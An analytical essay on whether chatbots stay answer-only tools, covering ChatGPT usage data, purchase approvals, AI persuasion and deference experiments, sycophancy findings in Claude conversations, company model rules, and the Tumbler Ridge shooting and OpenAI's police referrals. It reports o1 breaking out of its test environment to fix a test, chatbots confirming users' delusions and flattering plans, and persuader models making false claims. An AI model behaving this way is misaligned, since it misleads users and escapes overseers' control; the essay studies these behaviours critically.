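The best evidence of what people did with ChatGPT comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which sorted messages from consumer plans by purpose. About 49 per cent were "asking", or seeking information and advice. Another 40 per cent were "doing", or requesting finished output such as an email or some code, and 11 per cent were "expressing", with no clear request. Asking had grown faster than doing over the previous year, but doing was more common in messages about work, at 56 per cent.

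Most of the "doing" was work an oracle could do. A person who asks for a draft email still has to read it, decide whether to use it and send it. In mid-2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, nearly all of its use therefore left the acting to people, even though Operator had been available for months.

According to OpenAI, more than five million people a week were using Codex, its coding agent, in July 2026, and over a million of them used it for work outside software development. Five million is about 0.7 per cent of ChatGPT's audience a year earlier. The comparison is rough because it leaves out ChatGPT Work, which launched that month, and Dots, which did not yet exist. Still, it suggests that agents were adding a new kind of use for a minority while most people went on asking questions.

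The fact that people use AI heavily to answer questions is the best evidence against the claim that agents will replace tools. It is weaker evidence that people keep control of their decisions, because Cheng, Lam and colleagues found that people hand over a growing share of judgements in ordinary chats.

The learning half of Gwern's argument has also had mixed results. ChatGPT got most of its knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, which is how a tool learns, and agents were later built on top of it. Since 2024 OpenAI has also trained models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for solving problems by trial and error, and this has made them much better at mathematics and programming. But a model trained this way can still be used only to answer questions, so acting may be useful in training without being necessary in the product.

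A more pessimistic view is that such training gives a model habits that its owners can't switch off. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This is a real concern for anyone who hopes to keep a powerful model as a tool. But ChatGPT has a browser and access to email because OpenAI added them in separately announced steps, not because training made it behave more like an agent.

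### Where a person still has to say yes

When shopping came to ChatGPT in September 2025, users had to agree explicitly to each step of a purchase. Fortune (2025) predicted that they might later be able to authorise ChatGPT to buy things without checking back with them. Fourteen months later, Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reported that American subscribers approve purchases by a dot, as these agents are called, through ChatGPT Wallet. So users still approve purchases now that ChatGPT has gone from chatbot to agent.

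The approval step has probably survived because it takes users little time. Gwern's arithmetic is a strong argument against it for a trader who would delay thousands of orders a second. But a household makes few purchases in a day, and approving a new television takes seconds, while buying the wrong one is expensive.

ChatGPT Work lets users decide when it needs their permission, and employers can restrict what it does in their systems. ChatGPT asks before it sends a text through a user's Mac, but only "by default" (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI has also introduced "auto-review", in which one of its most advanced models examines important actions before they happen. This may well catch leaks that a tired employee would miss, but software now does some of the checking that used to be the reason for keeping a person involved.

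On money and health, ChatGPT still mostly advises. OpenAI's release notes from the autumn of 2026 describe features that connect to a user's bank accounts, credit report and health records. ChatGPT explains spending, investments and test results and suggests ways to save money. The notes don't mention it making trades, applying for loans or writing prescriptions. Doctors remain responsible for prescribing, and a mistake with savings or medicine is harder to undo than a wrong grocery order.

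Gwern allowed for these exceptions. They show that laws and liability can keep a system advisory even when its maker is building agents. But the pressure may remain, and systems in these fields now sometimes give advice without being asked. The credit feature, for example, can alert users to a new inquiry on their file.

### Can users still choose an answer-only system?

In practice they can, with some effort. Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) confirms that the Free plan and the cheap Go plan have no dot, and that subscribers who have one can pause it. Anyone can keep to the Chat tab, connect no accounts and copy the answers out by hand. This gives them something close to the chatbot of 2022, with web search and much better answers. People with some technical skill can go further and run a downloadable model offline on their own computer.

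OpenAI does not offer a separate product that it promises will only answer questions. Its desktop app includes Work and Codex even on the Free plan. Since October, users on every plan have been able to connect an Apple calendar and have ChatGPT change the entries. That month, OpenAI also made its most powerful chat model better at carrying out tasks with plugins, in the same tab where people ask questions.

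Free users lack a dot mainly because dots are expensive to run. Nobody at OpenAI has presented the Free plan as the safer design, and Altman told reporters in September to expect a mass-market version for "billions of people someday". If computing costs keep falling, cost will no longer be a reason to keep free users on the answer-only version.

Employees have less say because their employer decides whether they have Dots. When Dots launched, they were off by default for companies on the Enterprise plan. By 2 December, nine weeks later, OpenAI had turned them on by default, so an employer that wants its staff to have only a chatbot now has to switch them off.

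## Do people follow what a chatbot tells them?

An AI with no access to anyone's email or bank account can still affect what people do if they take its advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of how often people do so, run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In the trial, 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population each chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most of them discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

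Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but so did 59.5 per cent of the control group. Both figures are self-reported, and some participants may have wanted to please the researchers. Every group talked to the chatbot, so the trial can't show how many people would have done the same thing anyway.

People were not noticeably more careful when more was at stake. The researchers used software to grade how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and more than 60 per cent of participants followed even the advice graded highest on these measures. Among people who called their problem very serious, 62 per cent followed the advice. Most of the problems were fairly ordinary, and a filter removed the few harmful replies before anyone saw them, so the trial provides little evidence about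 people in a crisis.

The advice did not make people happier. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than people who had talked about hobbies, and by the follow-up the groups did not differ. People who followed the advice did feel better than people who ignored it, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who act on suggestions were already ready to change something. Defending an AI nanny by the good it does would require better results, since the chatbot apparently got people to act without improving their lives.

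### Chatbots with orders to persuade

In the advice trial, nobody told GPT-4o what participants should end up doing, but in research on political persuasion, the model is told which side to argue. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their minds, and then rate the statement again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues, and collected 76,977 responses. On average, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

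The researchers varied the models and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The researchers had a model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, then chose the one most likely to change the person's mind. The counterfactual oracle is meant to remove this incentive to select answers for their effect on the reader. Choosing replies this way made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so this kind of persuasion does not require a large company's resources.

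The most persuasive models packed the most checkable claims into a conversation, and they tended to get more of them wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model with every advantage would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing.

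Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the 2024 American presidential election, with more than 2,300 participants. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Kamala Harris's supporters moved almost four points out of 100 towards Donald Trump after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured him. Trump's supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that political advertising usually changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is loose, because someone can warm to a candidate by four points and still vote for the other one. In this experiment too, facts were among the most effective means of persuasion. The chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick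 to the truth.

By 2026, AI could out-persuade experts in text conversations. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight hours researching them, but the AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. The AI was still more persuasive after the debaters received eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against it and see what it would have written in their place.

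The AI was less persuasive when it had to write about 50 words at a time and wait a minute and a half before replying. Under these limits, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 without the limits. This gives some support to the idea behind the low-bandwidth oracle, that an AI allowed to say less has less influence, although Armstrong and O'Rourke had much tighter limits in mind.

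Participants could not tell good claims from bad ones, and whether they felt lied to had almost nothing to do with how many of the persuader's claims were false. The researchers also gave them a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.

### How often Claude's users hand over their decisions

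Persuasion experiments show how well a chatbot can persuade people when instructed to, but most people's chatbots have no such instructions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, language models classified the conversations and summarized groups of similar ones.

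The paper defines a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it gives people false beliefs, leads them to value judgements that are not authentically theirs, or gets them to act against their own values. Deferring to a chatbot or losing a skill does not count by itself. Under this definition, Oberman's driver, who can no longer find the way without directions, is not disempowered as long as the directions lead where the driver wants to go.

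Sharma and colleagues could rarely tell from a transcript what a user valued, so they mostly counted conversations with the potential to disempower the user, and graded that potential from none to severe. A severe case might be a user who relies on Claude for all moral judgements, or Claude telling a user that a delusion is true. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user returning to say they regretted sending a message.

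| What the researchers counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer still, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also depends heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

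In the relationship cases, some users asked Claude what to write to a partner or an ex, sent its words unchanged and came back for the next message. Claude supplied complete scripts, sometimes with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. A few users later told it that the message "wasn't me". The users had asked for the scripts, so Claude had not imposed itself on these decisions.

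Claude most often distorted users' beliefs through sycophancy, agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. Some users believed that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude told them that ordinary coincidences proved it. In such cases the chatbot follows the person, restating their belief with more confidence. Sycophancy comes partly from training, because developers reward models for answers that people rate highly, and people like agreement.

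In a separate set of more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings were below average only where users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, often by saying they regretted it. A company that trained its model on these ratings alone would therefore reward some of the behaviour it ought to discourage.

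Between late 2024 and late 2025, disempowering conversations also became more common among those that users rated. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or a different kind of user had started leaving ratings.

All these figures are rough. The researchers found that the classifier came within one grade of human judgements more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient test when there are only four grades. The method also probably misses most of the people who regret taking Claude's advice, because it detects regret only if they return to the same conversation to express it.

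### What happens when the answer is wrong

None of this shows whether people check what a chatbot tells them. One way to find out is to have the chatbot give wrong answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton business school gave 1,372 people puzzles based on a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

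Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and confidently wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that they were correct about 31 per cent of the time when the chatbot was wrong. Across the three experiments, participants accepted the faulty reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent of the time, according to Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

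Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's judgement as your own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and stays in charge of the reasoning. Their figures also show why using the chatbot could be sensible. If it is right in a share r of cases, the average gain in percentage points from having it is

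25r − 15(1 − r)

which is positive whenever r is above 0.375. So even people who checked its answers this badly would have gained from any chatbot that solved more than three puzzles in eight, assuming they followed it as readily as they did in the experiment.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people with access to AI advice still leave hard questions unanswered. They asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, choosing details that people seldom write about online so that the model would nearly always get them wrong. In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 per cent.

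In a later experiment, participants without AI rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100 and were right 28 per cent of the time, while those with AI rated theirs at 76 and were right 10 per cent of the time. Other participants with AI earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, so answering made sense only if they thought they were probably right. They asked the AI for help slightly less often and were right 17 per cent of the time, but they still hardly ever declined to answer.

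Contrary to the researchers' prediction, AI did not weaken the effect of the money on people's willingness to say "I don't know". In an experiment that reminded participants of the stakes before every question, the money made them decline more often by a similar amount whether or not they had AI. Even then, those with AI declined only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for those without it.

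In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen whether or not people had asked for it. Without money at stake, they declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions, compared with 35 per cent when there was no advice. People who had to ask for the advice declined almost as rarely, so an oracle that waits for a question would not have protected them much.

### Advice that changes nothing

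Other experiments have found that people like an AI's advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest had no discussion. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

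Participants rated ChatGPT as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It wrote about eight times as many words and gave reasons more often. Yet people who had talked to it planned to donate £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody. These differences could be due to chance, although the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

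One reason may be that ChatGPT adapted its advice to the person. When the researchers asked it directly to make the same decision, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, almost the same as for human advisers. It approved of the person's plan in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers, and never openly challenged the person. Participants noticed that it tended to agree with them, but the more an adviser agreed, the less manipulative they thought that adviser was.

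The Save the Children experiment was also about giving to charity, but its AI was instructed to raise money, and it tripled what professional fundraisers achieved. The two experiments used different models and very different sums, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap. Still, whether a chatbot changes people's behaviour probably depends a great deal on whether somebody has told it to.

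Persuasion also fades, as the follow-up surveys found.

| Study | What the AI had influenced | Time until follow-up | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Views on policy | 1 month | 36–42% of the effect |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Support for a candidate | 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Views on policy | 5–10 months | 1.9 points of 12.9 |
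| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Gifts to charity | About 4.5 months | Nothing detectable |

The effects of human persuaders faded at least as fast. A single conversation seems to have little lasting influence, which is reassuring about a one-off chat before an election. But an assistant that somebody talks to every day could renew the effect before it wears off, a possibility none of these experiments tested.

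People also discount an adviser they suspect of taking sides. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. Such distrust is healthy if the chatbot is biased, but a campaign could also protect a false belief by persuading people that the chatbot correcting it is partisan.

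### How to tell trust from deference

A person who accepts a wrong answer may have had good reasons to trust the chatbot. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) distinguishes appropriate delegation from deference that goes beyond what a system has shown it can do. This distinction makes the film experiments harder to interpret. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain their results because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants did not know that. Most of them had probably used chatbots that answer factual questions well, and somebody who is 76 per cent sure of an answer is right to give it when a wrong answer loses no more than a correct one gains.

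Following good advice can also be the better choice. For *How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, the Behavioural Insights Team (2025), a British research company, tested 3,793 adults on four common biases. One was the sunk-cost effect, in which people stick with a failing project because of what they have already spent on it. AI advice could reduce bias, depending on the AI's design and the type of bias.

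We can't tell trust from deference by measuring how many people follow advice, even when the advice is wrong. If a chatbot is right nine times out of ten on puzzles you can't solve yourself, you will do best by always following it. You will then accept all of its wrong answers, as will someone who never thinks about them.

An experiment could distinguish justified trust from deference by giving people a reason to stop following a chatbot. It could tell participants how often the chatbot had been right, and vary that figure between groups. It could also plant a clue in some of the wrong answers, such as a number that contradicts one in the question, after checking that people notice the clue when they work alone. People with justified trust would follow the chatbot less when its record was poor or a clue was present, while people who defer would follow it just as often. Researchers could run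 the same test on officials who rely on computer-generated scores.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Under these conditions, they overruled wrong advice more often. A gap between good and bad advice remained, but the change in behaviour suggests that participants weighed the AI's answers at least to some extent.

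Personal advice is harder to test because there is often no right answer, and it would be unethical to give people terrible advice as an experiment. Researchers can instead vary the reasons an AI gives. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice if it was badly justified. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an AI's moral recommendations influenced people about as much as social pressure from other humans did when the AI gave reasons, and less when it didn't. People therefore respond to reasons, but chatbots can produce plausible ones in bulk, and in the 2026 persuasion experiments false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

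Researchers would also have to look for deference where people actually use AI. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that people have long over-relied on automation, but have also rejected it after seeing it make mistakes. The same person might check every figure in a tax return prepared by a chatbot, yet send a breakup message it wrote without changing a word.

### The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote

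The companies respond to these problems by describing in writing how a model should treat its users and then training it to behave that way. OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is a constitution, whose current version it published in January 2026.

The Model Spec forbids the assistant from steering users to serve its own agenda, and it counts selective emphasis and leaving out relevant facts as steering. The assistant should not flatter people or agree with everything they say. If a plan seems to conflict with a user's wider goals, the assistant should point this out and then respect the user's decision. It should also support people's ties to others so that they don't become emotionally dependent on it.

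Anthropic's constitution says Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. It says Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society. It also treats paternalism and moralising as failures. Reliance on Claude is acceptable under the constitution if people would approve of it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can simply write it, unless the person has said they want to learn or Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in their interest.

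That last exception gives Claude some room to act as a nanny. It would have to decide, perhaps from a few messages, that a user is relying on it too much, and then hold back help for the user's own good. Most people would want Claude to do this for someone like those Sharma and colleagues describe, who asks it whether to shower or eat first. A student who only wants the answer may find it insulting.

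Written rules work only if training enforces them. Sharma and colleagues tested one part of Anthropic's training, a preference model built to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness so that training can favour the better ones. They had Claude write 3,600 test conversations that invited disempowering replies, and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. Claude then generated 32 replies to each, and the preference model picked the best. Its picks were disempowering about as often as replies chosen at random. The preference model therefore did little to correct the problem, though it did not make it noticeably worse, as training on raw user ratings might. The experiment did not cover other training methods that companies use, including training on examples generated from the written rules.

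HumanAgencyBench tests finished assistants on several behaviours that the documents describe. In 2025 it found that Anthropic's models were the best overall at supporting users' control over their lives, but the worst at avoiding manipulating users' values. These results predate the current constitution, and the benchmark applies its own standards rather than the companies'.

The rules against sycophancy and steering can conflict, so even a perfect test would need a definition of what obeying them means when they do. In the lottery experiment, ChatGPT seems to have broken the rule against sycophancy, because it approved of nearly everyone's plan and never argued. But it did well on the rule against steering. Although it would have given all £97 to charity, it let people keep most of the money without pressing its own view on them.

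## Tumbler Ridge: pressure on a chatbot company to watch and report

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules against flattery and steering protect the person using the chatbot. After a mass shooting in western Canada in February 2026, ministers, bereaved families and a provincial government demanded that OpenAI also protect people who might never have used ChatGPT, by watching for dangerous users and warning the police. A company that does this not only answers questions but also decides who looks dangerous enough to report to the police, much as Multivac did in its daily lists for Corrections officers.

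### The account OpenAI closed

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school before killing herself, according to the police account in Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). About 25 other people were hurt. Later that month, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned an account of hers the previous June without telling the police.

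OpenAI does not dispute this. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to inform the police. They closed the account but saw no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI found that she had used a second account and referred that account to the police.

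The letter leaves out a dispute inside the company that journalists and lawyers have described. The Next Web (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described gun violence scenarios. Some of them saw an imminent risk of serious harm and recommended calling the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. The province alleges in its lawsuit that Altman was among the leaders who overruled the safety team.

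| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the account in June 2025 and did not tell the police | O'Leary's letter | OpenAI confirms it |
| Some staff recommended calling the police | Wall Street Journal reporting, repeated in the lawsuit | Untested in court |
| Altman personally helped to overrule them | The lawsuit, citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal | Untested in court |
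| The shooter used ChatGPT to plan the attack | The lawsuit | Untested in court |
| A warning could have prevented the attack | The lawsuit | Untested in court |

The last claim may be the hardest to prove. It depends on what the police would have done with a report in the summer of 2025, about eight months before the attack, and on whether that would still have made a difference in February.

Within weeks, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa and threatened to legislate if the company did not quickly improve its safety measures, Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures* (2026) reported. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that in March Solomon asked Altman to have every message flagged in the past year checked again for possible referral. Altman said he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not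 alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", DW reported.

By September, survivors and families had brought 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Eby blamed the newest claims on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation. *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026) reports that OpenAI sought dismissal of the claims and that its lawyers argued any case belonged in British Columbia. A ruling on where to hold a trial would not settle whether OpenAI should have called the police.

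The province filed its own suit in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. It wants damages towards costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. That week, The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reported that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, had asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to provide accountability where AI is involved. The province cannot make that change itself because criminal law is a federal matter in Canada.

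### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI had already made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for staff to treat the risk as imminent. She wrote that under the new criteria the company would report the account it had banned in June 2025. She dated the work on the criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI had apparently begun loosening them before the shooting. It evidently did not go back and apply them to every account it had already closed, which Solomon asked it to do in March.

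OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the process. Software scans what users write and how they behave. Trained staff look at each flagged account or conversation in context, then dismiss the flag, close the account or send the case for a more detailed investigation. If the investigation suggests an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and users can appeal against a ban.

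On 30 October, OpenAI said in *Community safety report and new protections for teens* that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It also announced new limits on ChatGPT, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) describes. If a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. It will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Users will get less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. OpenAI said the changes would begin within weeks.

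These limits make ChatGPT less like an oracle, because the answer to a question will now depend partly on what the user wrote before. Suppose a novelist spends a week on a murder scene and then asks how a poison affects the body. She might get a vaguer reply than somebody who had spent the week planning a holiday, and she might not know why. OpenAI has not defined the warning signs and says it is still working on how to recognise them reliably. Still, it makes sense for OpenAI to restrict answers on weaker evidence than it needs for calling the police, because a mistaken restriction wastes some of the novelist's time, while a mistaken police referral could do her far more harm.

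Ending a chat is harder to assess. It denies a dangerous person further help, but it also cuts off lonely or angry people who were never going to hurt anybody and may have had no one else to talk to. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to calm such conversations and point people to support, which ChatGPT can't do once the chat is over.

The 200 referrals are hard to interpret. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI did not say which countries' authorities received them, how many led to arrests or how the figure compared with earlier quarters. The company said that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports as evidence.

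One of those reports concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT for about two months to talk through killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. He must have been arrested in June, so he can't be one of the 200 people or cases that OpenAI counted from July onwards.

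His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the omission is important because chatbots can be sycophantic, and nobody can tell from half a conversation who introduced an idea or whether the user was playing along with a story. But the referral may have saved a child's life. The case is weak support for either side until a court has heard the evidence.

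### Suits over suicide and alerts to families

OpenAI faces separate lawsuits over harm to its own users. *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT* describes several wrongful-death suits alleging that ChatGPT coached teenagers to take their own lives or responded badly when they expressed suicidal feelings. OpenAI has denied the allegations in the case of Adam Raine, who died at 16.

An oracle shouldn't coach anyone towards anything, so ChatGPT would only have to behave like an oracle to resolve the complaint about coaching. To respond well to a suicidal teenager, the chatbot also has to look past the question to the welfare of the person asking, as a nanny does, and few people would want it to do otherwise.

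In autumn 2025, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents link their account to their child's. Parents cannot read the conversations. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), parents may receive an alert if software and trained reviewers find possible signs of serious self-harm, but the alert includes only the information they need to keep the teenager safe. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026, OpenAI has also told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

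In April, OpenAI announced that it would soon let adult users name a "trusted contact" to be notified if the user might need support. This is easier to reconcile with an oracle than an alert to the police or a parent, because the user has agreed to it in advance. Someone who knows they tend to hide a crisis from their friends might reasonably want ChatGPT to tell one of them. The feature would not help people who never name a contact, who may include the most isolated users.

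OpenAI also uses software to estimate which users are under 18, and gives them a more restricted version of ChatGPT. This protects teenagers who lie about their age, but an adult mistaken for a minor has to prove their age by giving personal information to an outside company, Persona, to get the regular version back. OpenAI hasn't said how often the software makes this mistake.

### Does a chatbot company have a duty to warn?

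The best-known legal case on the duty to warn concerns a therapist. In 1969, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the student and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her family, and about two months later he killed her.

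Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court ruled that when a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this might mean warning the intended victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

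If the reports about the dispute inside OpenAI are right, some of its employees were in a similar position. They had read the conversations, believed people were in danger and had information the police did not. A phone call would have been a small burden compared with the loss of eight lives. A company is also hard to defend if it thinks a user is too dangerous to have a ChatGPT account but sees no reason to tell anybody else.

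But the court based the therapist's duty on a special relationship with the patient. A therapist has professional training, meets the patient in person and can ask what a remark meant. OpenAI's reviewers see text from a stranger, one of hundreds of millions of users. Judges would have to decide whether the company's relationship with a user is enough to create a duty, and they might first have to decide whether California's law applies.

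*Tarasoff* also concerned a threat that the patient had volunteered, and it did not require therapists to look for dangerous people. A duty to act on what OpenAI's staff have already read is therefore a smaller step than a duty to scan every conversation. But if a court imposed only the smaller duty, companies could have a reason to stop monitoring, since they would not have to report threats they never read. To prevent this, a government would have to require monitoring by law. Two weeks after the shooting, Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged Canadian ministers to extend a planned online safety law to chatbots.

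Justice William Clark, dissenting in *Tarasoff*, argued that patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts, so fewer would get help and more people might be hurt. His argument applies at least as well to chatbots. Many people tell ChatGPT things they tell nobody else, partly because no person seems to be listening. If they come to expect a visit from the police, those who have violent thoughts but no plan may stop mentioning those thoughts. We can't easily measure how many would, because the records don't show what people keep to themselves. People who do plan violence have the strongest reason to keep quiet, so monitoring could become less useful as more people learn about it.

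ChatGPT conversations were never wholly private. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that people read users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contain sensitive personal information. A user might reasonably conclude either that strangers who can read her messages to improve a product can also read them to save a life, or that they should not read them for either purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* warns that companies and governments have used child safety to weaken privacy before, and questions whether protecting one must always weaken the other.

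### Why an accurate detector mostly accuses the wrong people

Privacy aside, the main practical difficulty is that very few users are planning violence. Take an invented example. A chatbot has a billion users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. The company's detector catches 99 per cent of these and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everybody else. The number of correct alarms is

100 × 0.99 = 99

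and the number of false ones is

999,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

so only about one flagged person in 10,000 is planning anything. The detector is better than any real one is likely to be, and a flag from it multiplies the odds that a user is planning violence by 990. But those odds started at about one in ten million. For even half of its alarms to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in ten million.

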